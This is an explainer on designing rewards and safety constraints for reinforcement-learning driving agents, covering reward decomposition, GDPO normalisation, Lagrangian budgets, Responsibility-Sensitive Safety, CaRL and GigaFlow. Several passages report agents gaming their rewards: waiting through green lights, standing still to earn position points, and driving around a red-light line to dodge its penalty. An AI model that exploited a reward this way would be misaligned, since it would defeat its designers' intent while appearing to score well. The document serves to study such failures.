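Vamplew and colleagues wanted an agent to be able to show, after an accident, which tradeoff it had made. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using separate values for this kind of explanation. The simplest explanation subtracts one action's values from another's, component by component. Suppose braking beats holding speed by 6 points on safety and 1 on traffic law, but loses by 3 on progress and 2 on comfort. Braking is then better by 2 points overall.

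Such a list becomes hard to read with dozens of components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 5 points and safety alone contributes 6, so the explanation is that the car braked for safety.

Splitting the values for this purpose need not make the agent worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, on a simulated highway, an agent with split values learned about as well as one without.

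The explanation is only as good as the agent's predictions. If a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian, its safety values for braking and driving on will be nearly equal, and the explanation will be that the car drove on because that was better for progress. An investigator would learn that the network detected no danger, but not why. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them. These explanations also mislead if each component's values assume that future actions will be chosen for that component alone, because the agent will not choose its actions that way.

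### Normalising each reward before adding

Many developers of language models now train without a value network. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm scores each answer and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$, and std is the standard deviation, or spread, of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_j$ more likely and the others less likely. When there are several rewards, such as one for being correct and one for being brief, developers usually add them and then apply this formula to the total.

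*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same normalised score whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, which preserves the difference.

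| Total rewards of the two answers | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising them, an answer that is better on both rewards gets no more credit than one that is better on only one. GDPO normalises each reward first, which gives the answer that is better on both twice as much credit. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO also helps when several answers reach the same total in different ways, but it can't do so with two equally weighted rewards, because the normalised scores cancel exactly.

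One experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools in a fixed format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a mathematics competition, another small model had to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens, or word pieces. It got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the limit less often with GDPO. The untrained model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO made the answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy but did not make the model better at mathematics. With three rewards for writing code, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, and GDPO produced slightly fewer bugs.

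Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the length limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Such a reward is still a single number, but it puts correctness first, much as a ranking does.

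Unlike splitting the values for a fixed policy, normalising each reward changes what the agent aims for. Dividing by the spread gives a component more weight when the options in a group barely differ on it. Suppose a driving model proposes eight paths that are identical except that one hits a pedestrian and another is 1% less comfortable. Each of these two paths gets the same normalised score, about −2.5, on the component where it is worse. With equal weights, the slight discomfort counts as much as the collision.

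### A test on driving scores

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders of adding and normalising on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that scores planned driving from 0 to 1. They started with a model that had learned from human driving and trained it further on four components: avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable part of the road, driving in the right direction, and a combination of progress, comfort and similar qualities. They tried equal weights, and also weights chosen to fix the starting model's faults, with 80% on staying on the road.

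| Further training | Recorded scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, add first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalise first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Chosen weights, add first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Chosen weights, normalise first | 0.623 | 0.385 |

Normalising the components before adding them was better every time, and it made the weights more effective. With this order, moving from equal to chosen weights raised the share of recorded scenes in which the car stayed on the road from 66% to 77%. When the algorithm added first, the same change raised it only from 63% to 64%. Girgis and colleagues explain that adding first favours whichever component varies most, whatever weight the designer gives it.

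The model drove worse than before with all four weighted sums. It made more progress along the route but left the road and crashed more often. Normalising the values before adding them reduced this decline but did not determine the right weights.

Dividing by the spread may itself be harmful in driving. *NoRD* (2026) trained a driving model on a single combined score from an earlier version of the benchmark. The model scored 77.2 out of 100 when trained with the division and 85.6 without it. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, however, a model trained without the division never learned the required format.

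## Is safety better treated as a constraint than as a weighted term?

All four weighted sums that Girgis and colleagues tried on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark made their driving model worse. A designer can state the result the weights should produce instead of guessing better weights. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected return $J_R$ from progress, comfort and everything else in the reward, while keeping its expected cost $J_C$, such as the number of collisions per trip, at or below a limit $d$.

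### How the Lagrangian method finds a weight

The Lagrangian method, the most common way to solve such problems, turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the size of the penalty change during training:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent drives a batch of trips, and the algorithm records reward and cost separately.
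2. One network learns each action's value for reward, $Q_R$, and another learns its expected cost, $Q_C$.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to favour actions with a high $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$.
4. It then adjusts the multiplier according to how far the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ is from the budget, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. If the agent would stay within the budget anyway, the multiplier drops to zero. If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier keeps rising until progress has little effect on the objective.

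The fourth step is also unreliable when accidents are rare. Nearly every batch contains no collision and lowers the multiplier slightly, and then a single crash raises it sharply. Researchers therefore often limit a more frequent event instead, such as driving too close to other cars.

### An answer that no fixed weight gives

Suppose a car has two policies and a limit of 0.1 expected collisions per 10,000 trips. The fast policy earns 10 points per trip, with 0.3 expected collisions per 10,000 trips, and the slow policy earns 4 points, with none. The car earns the most within the limit by driving fast on a third of its trips. It then averages 0.3/3 = 0.1 expected collisions per 10,000 trips and (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6 points per trip.

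| Weight on collisions | Score of fast | Score of slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 − 5.7 = 4.3 | 4 | Always fast |
| 20 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 | Every mixture ties |
| 21 | 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 | 4 | Always slow |

A fixed weight of 20 allows the right mixture but gives the agent no reason to prefer it to driving fast on every trip. The Lagrangian method produces the mixture by alternating between the fast and slow policies. With a step size of 10, each update with the fast policy raises the multiplier by 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2, and each update with the slow policy lowers it by 1. Once the multiplier reaches 20, two slow updates cancel each fast one, so the agent uses the fast policy a third of the time. But the mixture exists only as an average over training, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may get a car that always drives fast.

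A real car can also drive at speeds in between. If a moderate policy earned 7 points at a cost of 0.1, it would beat the mixture, and any fixed weight between 15 and 30 would select it. The Lagrangian method would then only save the designer from searching for that weight. If the moderate policy earned 5 points, neither a fixed weight nor the Lagrangian method would select it, because the mixture earns 6 at the same cost.

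### Should a car randomise its safety?

A car that drives fast on a random third of its trips meets the budget on average, which may be enough if only the total number of injuries matters. Choosing the trips at random also avoids placing all the extra risk on one neighbourhood.

But a pedestrian who meets the car on a fast trip faces three times the risk limit. After a crash, the company would have to explain that the car had randomly picked a driving style that exceeds the limit on its own. Traffic law doesn't let drivers offset one trip above the speed limit with two below it. Randomising seems defensible only if each driving style would be tolerable on its own. A regulator could require this by applying the risk limit to every trip, which in the example leaves only the slow policy and lowers the return from 6 to 4.

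A budget for average cost can also hide unplanned differences between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of 10 others. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. This matters most for costs that build up during a trip, such as time spent too close to other cars.

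### Safety Gym and its successors

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. It argued that a designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety, and that beyond some point, making a system safer has little practical value. A constraint's limit marks that point, while a weighted sum keeps rewarding further safety improvements at the same rate.

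They tested the idea with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the budget was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, relative to PPO trained without information about hazards. TRPO is another standard algorithm, and CPO is a constrained version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty at every update.

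| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, hazards ignored | 100% | 100% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

The Lagrangian agents nearly met the budget but gave up most of the return. With a four-legged robot, they earned 0% and 5% of the unconstrained return, so they were safe mainly because they achieved almost nothing. Over training, they also accumulated about a quarter as much safety cost as the agent that ignored hazards, because these algorithms learn about unsafe events only by experiencing them. The comparison shows that a multiplier can enforce a budget, but not that it works better than a well-chosen fixed penalty, which wasn't tested.

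Newer tests show that agents often exceed even the budget. Tetteh and Fleming measured five standard methods on three navigation tasks from a later version of the benchmark, again with a budget of 25. The average cost was within the budget in only one case, where it was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes in that case averaged 139. Across all cases, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Stricter constraints, including some aimed at the worst episodes, reduced the return to almost nothing before those episodes came within budget. Similar methods did work on two simulated running tasks with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often an agent can produce an episode that is both safe and high-scoring.

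*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated racing. Three constrained methods stayed within a cost limit of 25 on the easiest level, but every run exceeded it on the next level, with average costs from 45 to 133.

### Constraints in driving

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. In this comparison, a violation is a collision or a traffic offence that ends the trip, and a car counts as stuck if it runs out of time without making enough progress.

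| Method | Violations | Stuck | Trips completed | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 |
| New framework with a safety filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 |

The Lagrangian method cut violations by about 9 percentage points, but the share of trips on which the car got stuck rose by about 10 percentage points. That is an improvement if a stuck car is much less harmful than a crashed one. A larger fixed penalty might have had the same effect, since the reward function subtracted only 50 for a collision and added 50 for arriving.

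The new framework adds a filter outside the learned policy. The filter limits how quickly the car may approach the edge of a safe region and replaces any action that would break this limit with the closest one that wouldn't. In denser traffic, violations rose to 35.3% without a constraint, 23.1% with the Lagrangian method and 7.9% with the new framework. The framework also trains the agent on the worst quarter of its predicted outcomes, so the filter may not be the only reason for its lower violation rate.

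Girgis and colleagues also trained their driving model with constraints. They set each cost to 1 if a planned path broke a rule and 0 otherwise, so each budget was a simple rate. At most 1% of paths could involve an at-fault collision, leave the drivable part of the road or go in the wrong direction. These are the results on recorded scenes, with every component normalised before adding:

| Further training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road | Progress | Overall score |
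|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Chosen weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constraints | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With constraints, training improved the model instead of making it worse, though the car made somewhat less progress. The multipliers adapted as the car's faults changed. The car first learned to stay on the road, and when it began to collide more often, the multiplier on collisions rose sharply. The comparison did not test the final multipliers as fixed weights, so it is unclear whether adjusting the weights during training helped or whether the final weights were simply better.

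The constrained model still missed all three 99% targets. On synthetic scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. Girgis and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that fell to zero whenever a path broke one of the rules. The model trained with it scored 0.612 on the recorded scenes, worse than the model without further training, perhaps because a reward of zero for every bad path doesn't distinguish the less bad ones from the worse ones.

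### Reconciling safety with efficiency

Multipliers can also swing up and down during training without settling. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, present a method called DSAC-H that learns separate values for reward and cost but combines them differently. Let $g_r$ be the change to the policy that would improve the reward fastest and $g_c$ the change that would reduce the cost fastest. The usual update is the weighted sum $\hat{g} = g_r + \lambda g_c$. DSAC-H instead looks near $\hat{g}$ for the update $h$ that does most for whichever objective gains least:

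$$\max_h\ \min\big(g_r^{\top} h,\ g_c^{\top} h\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert h - \hat{g} \rVert \le \rho\,\lVert \hat{g} \rVert$$

Suppose a network has two parameters, with $g_r = (2, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, their sum is $(1, 1)$, which improves the reward by 2 and leaves safety unchanged. With $\rho = 0.9$, the value used in the study, DSAC-H gives roughly $(0.75, 2.25)$, which improves both by 1.5.

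On simulated multi-lane roads, the trained car drove 600 km without a collision. That is good compared with many of the agents described so far, but a car that crashed once every 200 km on average would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a sober teenager crashes about once every 75,000 km.

DSAC-H also doesn't enforce a budget. Zhang and colleagues state the constraint as an expected cost of at most zero, but their cost is positive whenever another car is within 50 metres ahead in the same lane, so no car can meet the constraint in traffic. They kept the weight fixed at 1 and compared the method only with the algorithm it extends. The results suggest that balancing the two updates can help, but they provide little evidence about constraints.

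### Taking safety out of learning

A learned policy may break its limit however carefully the designer trains it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with a hard override on control tasks in which an agent decides how long to wait between commands. The paper reports no violations with the override, which replaces any action predicted to break the safety condition. With the penalty, a simulated quadrotor's violation rate was 35% at its best and 59% at the end of training.

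Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a similar division for cars in 2016, because they thought penalties for very rare accidents would make returns too noisy to learn from. The learned part of their system outputs only "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner with no learned parts turns these into a path for the next second.

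The planner scores each path by adding up a penalty for each desire. To give way, for example, the car should reach the point where the paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If the other vehicle gets there after 0.6 seconds and the car after 0.8, the car is 0.3 seconds too early, so the penalty is 0.3. The planner weighs these penalties against each other, but it rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. A badly trained policy can therefore output desires that would produce a reckless merge, but the planner won't carry out the merge if it predicts a collision.

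Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described their merging test as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, because it used proprietary software and data. The design's safety also depends on predictions of what other drivers will do, since a path that looks clear is dangerous if another driver does something unexpected.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year later, the same researchers replaced predictions of what other drivers will do with limits on what they might reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It formalises five rules:

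- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rules don't promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it. The aim is that it never causes one. For the first rule, the car needs enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes hard:

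$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least $b_r$, and the formula assumes the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$.

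Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If the gap falls below that, the rear car has to start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

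Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this procedure never hits the car in front, as long as that car stays within the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. They extend the argument to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rules for keeping a safe distance along the road.

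### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The guarantee holds only within the assumed limits. In the example, if the front car could brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance would be 27 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 47 metres, and a car that kept such gaps everywhere would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and argue that regulators should choose the limits. Whoever sets them must still trade safety against progress when deciding how badly to assume other drivers might behave.

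Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list reasons why a car may not know the braking rates it needs to calculate a safe following distance. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The car's own brakes may be wet, worn or overheated, and ice, slopes and bends all change how quickly it can stop. If rain halves the rear car's braking rate to 3 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises from 22 to about 59 metres. Sensor errors prevent any proof of safety from being complete, and a car that assumed the worst about everything would be one few people wanted to use.

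Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail because it compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car follows a lorry, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The lorry can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the car at 8, after a response time of one second. If the car holds its speed until it brakes, the formula gives 20 + 25 − 50 = −5 metres, so any gap counts as safe. But the car gets 2 metres closer before it brakes and another 2 metres closer before it slows to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 4 metres. They give a corrected formula and also suggest dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own limits, although the car then has to recognise which category it is in.

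Another objection is that RSS can hold a car responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when doing so helped other road users, as *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out.

### Choosing the budget

A designer can choose a budget without considering how the reward is scaled. If the designer in the two-policy example doubled the points for progress, the multiplier would rise from 20 to 40 and the car would still drive fast on a third of its trips. With a fixed weight of 21, the same change would switch the car from always driving slowly to always driving fast.

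However, a budget fixes the number of collisions regardless of how much reward the car must give up to prevent them. Suppose that in another town the slow policy earned 9.9 points, almost as many as the fast one. The constrained car would still drive fast on a third of its trips, for an average gain of just 0.03 points, because its objective doesn't reward being safer than the budget requires. The multiplier would settle at about 0.33, so a collision would count for one sixtieth as much as in the first town. A fixed weight of 20 would make the car always drive slowly there, which most people would surely prefer. A designer can combine the two methods by keeping a collision penalty in the reward and adding a budget as an upper limit.

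Someone still has to choose the budget. A budget of zero would put safety strictly first, as in the Safety First axiom, but the car would have to stay parked. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, since designers can write a bad cost function as easily as a bad reward. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, and that a rule against hitting people stays useful when the task changes.

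Regulators already make some of these choices. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is above a threshold (*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, 2024). This rule defines which collisions a car must be able to prevent, but a budget also has to specify whose injuries count. A car could meet a single limit on all collisions by protecting its passengers better while hitting more pedestrians, unless the regulator sets a separate limit for people outside the car.

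## Can one simple reward, or one with adjustable weights, do as well?

Ranked objectives need thresholds, constraints need budgets, and separately learned values need weights when the agent adds them up. A designer who has to choose such numbers anyway may prefer to put the effort into a better scalar reward, which works with standard algorithms and needs only one value function. In 2025, two research teams trained strong simulated drivers with scalar rewards. CaRL cut the reward down to little more than finishing the route, while GigaFlow kept a long weighted sum and let the weights vary.

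### A reward for finishing the route

CaRL earns points only for covering its route. *CaRL* gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Here $\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route covered during the step, so a whole trip earns at most 100 points. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the points for progress when the car drives badly. The speeding factor, for example, falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Driving on the wrong side of the road earns nothing, and coming within a second of a collision halves the reward for the next 500 steps.

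The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from its route or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 point for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. A crash therefore reduces the car's total reward mainly by ending the episode before it can earn more points.

With a weighted sum, a car can earn points for one component while neglecting another. A car parked neatly in its lane, for example, might earn points for position. CaRL's reward gives that car nothing, because it multiplies progress by the other factors and the car's progress is zero. Speeding also reduces the total reward. At 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the car covers ground 8% faster but earns half as much per metre, and it can't make up the difference because the route has a fixed length.

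The reward still fails one of the checks that Knox and colleagues proposed, because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 while a parked car scores 0. A small crash penalty does less harm here than in most of the rewards they studied, because a fast trip and a slow one earn the same total and only discounting favors the fast one.

That reason is stronger than it looks. CaRL trained with a discount factor of 0.99 at ten decisions a second, so waiting one second reduces the value of all future reward by almost 10%. On a 1 km training route, at the 16 km/h that CaRL averaged in tests, the discounted value of the road ahead is about 4.6 points. Waiting one second therefore loses about 0.44 points and a crash loses about 5.6, so it is worth accepting a crash risk of nearly 8% to save one second. The reward still trades safety against time, but the discount factor now sets the trade-off,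 and few designers would look for it there.

### The car that waits at green lights

The researchers compared their reward with the one used by Roach, an older agent for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds points for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. Under this reward shaping, a car stopped at a red light earns full points for speed because the desired speed is zero. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one, which earned steady points with no risk of a collision.

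Many training runs eventually got past this stage, but traces of it remained. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 once it was through. The researchers suspect that slowing down improved its chances of catching the next red light. CaRL's reward closes this loophole because a trip can't earn more than 100 points, however long it lasts.

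The hand-written rules also limited how well Roach could drive. They set the lane and where to change lanes, and a training episode ended if the car moved more than 3.5 metres from that lane. When another vehicle was in the way, the car had to stop and wait, even on a fast road, but often it failed to stop and the two collided.

### Larger batches reverse the result

The researchers trained agents on each reward with PPO for 10 million simulated steps and tested them on 36 CARLA routes with staged dangerous situations. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. The results depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over in each update.

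| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's step-by-step rewards helped when mini-batches were small, but with larger ones its agents stood still on many routes and collected reward for their position and direction. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but not to steer. The researchers suggest that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise push an agent out of this behavior.

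Large mini-batches matter because they let developers run many simulators in parallel. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64. It started from 31, not 38, because the researchers had given the agent a wider but coarser view of the road, which was harder to learn from with little data. PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored 73, but it receives advance information about which dangerous situation is coming and has special rules for some of them. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite and hit other vehicles about twice as often.

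Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, 42 points below CaRL. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because CaRL also had better training settings and 30 times as much data. With equal data, the best results for the two rewards were 38 and 34, a difference smaller than the variation between Roach's training runs. The stronger evidence for the simple reward is that it kept working as the mini-batches grew. The researchers did not train an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps with small mini-batches, which would have shown whether more data could make up for the reward's faults.

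The experiment also didn't test splitting the objective, since none of the agents ranked its objectives, learned a separate value for each or had a safety budget. Splitting Roach's reward would not have removed the fault, because a separate value function for speed would also have favoured waiting at a green light. A strict ranking with collisions first might even have made the fault worse, because a stationary car rarely causes a crash.

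CaRL's reward is also only relatively simple. It has six ways to end an episode and five penalty factors. One factor penalises distance from the lane centre, which Knox and colleagues would call shaping. The researchers kept it because without it the car ignored the lanes and used the whole width of the road. They also had to change the reward for nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, where every scene lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could lose no more reward, and agents learned to drive aggressively. The researchers added a bonus for every step without a serious infraction, and this bonus made up 60% of the available reward.

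### Choosing the weights after training

GigaFlow postpones the choice of weights instead of trying to avoid it. In Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum of terms for reaching a goal, collisions, lane position, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. Every simulated road user draws its own weights at random, and the network receives them as an input along with what it observes:

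$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, w)$$

The network therefore learns a range of driving styles. After training, a developer can try different weights and see how the car drives with each set, without retraining the network.

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. One network controlled up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. A car could not see its neighbours' reward weights, so it had to learn to cope with all these driving styles. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. To avoid wasting effort on uneventful driving, the algorithm discarded samples whose outcomes the network already predicted well, which made up as much as 80% of the total.

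The same network beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of their data. In 44,097 scenes from one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and its own fault. In a long simulation with every car's reward weights set to prioritise safety, cars averaged 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours GigaFlow because all the other cars ran the same careful network and the simulator gave each car its neighbours' positions and speeds directly, which ruled out camera errors.

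Even so, no other agent described so far comes close to the collision record of GigaFlow's agent, which learned from a weighted sum. Many of the weighted sums that did badly compared with rankings and constraints might have done much better with more training and more varied traffic. GigaFlow's success came from scale and self-play as well as its randomised weights.

A 2026 attempt to reproduce GigaFlow fell far short. Sisask et al. used networks about a tenth of the size and simulated at most 630 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. Their agents had driving scores between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, where GigaFlow scored between 92 and 99. In their simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it crosses the line. Some cars avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line. This accounted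 for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. Most of the others came from a difference between their definition of running a red light and CARLA's.

The researchers had set every penalty to the highest weight used in training, but this made no difference because a car that drives around the line never triggers the penalty. Adjusting the weights can correct a bad trade-off between parts of the reward, but it doesn't help when a penalty fails to detect the behavior it is meant to discourage.

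Cars trained by self-play may also settle on habits that suit other copies of themselves but not people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedies (elaborate rewards and randomised training conditions) as "brittle and labor-intensive". They add a small amount of recorded human driving instead.

### Simple, complex and adjustable rewards in unfamiliar traffic

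BehaviorBench tests whether policies trained by self-play can drive among other kinds of driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for this benchmark on three types of reward. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex one penalises collisions and leaving the road more heavily, and adds terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing. The third type has randomised weights, which the policy receives as an input, as in GigaFlow.

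After long training, the policy with the simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard formula for keeping their distance, which it had not encountered in training, and more training didn't steadily reduce that rate. The gap between the two rates was even wider with the complex reward.

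The policy with the simple reward also drove roughly. On nuPlan it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort and 67 overall, while PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, scored 95 and 92. The rough driving came from the lack of a comfort term in the reward rather than from a badly chosen weight.

In 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions between cars, the learned policy scored 47 and PDM-Closed 24, with the formula-driven cars as traffic. In 1,000 random scenes, PDM-Closed led by 64 to 59. A combination of the two scored highest in both sets, with 48 and 66. It uses PDM-Closed's hand-written rules whenever they produce an acceptable path and the learned policy otherwise.

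The researchers tested the adjustable policy with three sets of weights, which they called aggressive, normal and cautious. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious one caused slightly more than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that hesitating in dense traffic can itself create dangerous situations. The weights may also contribute, because the cautious setting doubles the normal setting's penalty for discomfort, and so penalizes hard braking more, but leaves the collision penalty the same.

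The main comparison of planners includes the policy with the simple reward but not the one with adjustable weights, so it doesn't show which drives better under equal conditions. Distelzweig and colleagues say that GigaFlow's randomised weights produce robust drivers, but that the method needs a huge amount of training and the designer still has to search for a good range of weights.

### Which weights should passengers control?

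A car that can change its reward weights during a trip could let its passengers set some of them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let passengers set four weights, for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness. A fifth part of the reward stays fixed and covers collisions, lane keeping, speed limits and progress. The agent learns a separate value for each of the five parts, so this design both splits the objective and makes it adjustable.

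In the CARLA simulator, the car drove faster as the weight on speed rose. Its jerk decreased with more weight on comfort and increased with more weight on aggressiveness. Surmann and colleagues report that the car could still avoid collisions and complete its routes as the preferences changed. The test left out traffic lights, which the car ignored.

The risk of a collision can change even when the collision penalty is fixed, because the aggressiveness term rewards hard acceleration and sharp turning, and that reward can offset the penalty. The same thing happens in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. The collision penalty is the same in fast and comfort modes, but the reward for speed is twice as large in fast mode, so a passenger who asks for a fast ride halves the collision penalty relative to the speed reward.

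That framework also has a stop command for emergencies. In this mode, the reward depends only on whether the car is braking or stationary and drops the terms for collisions and traffic rules. A passenger who panicked and gave the command on a busy road could cause a rear-end collision.

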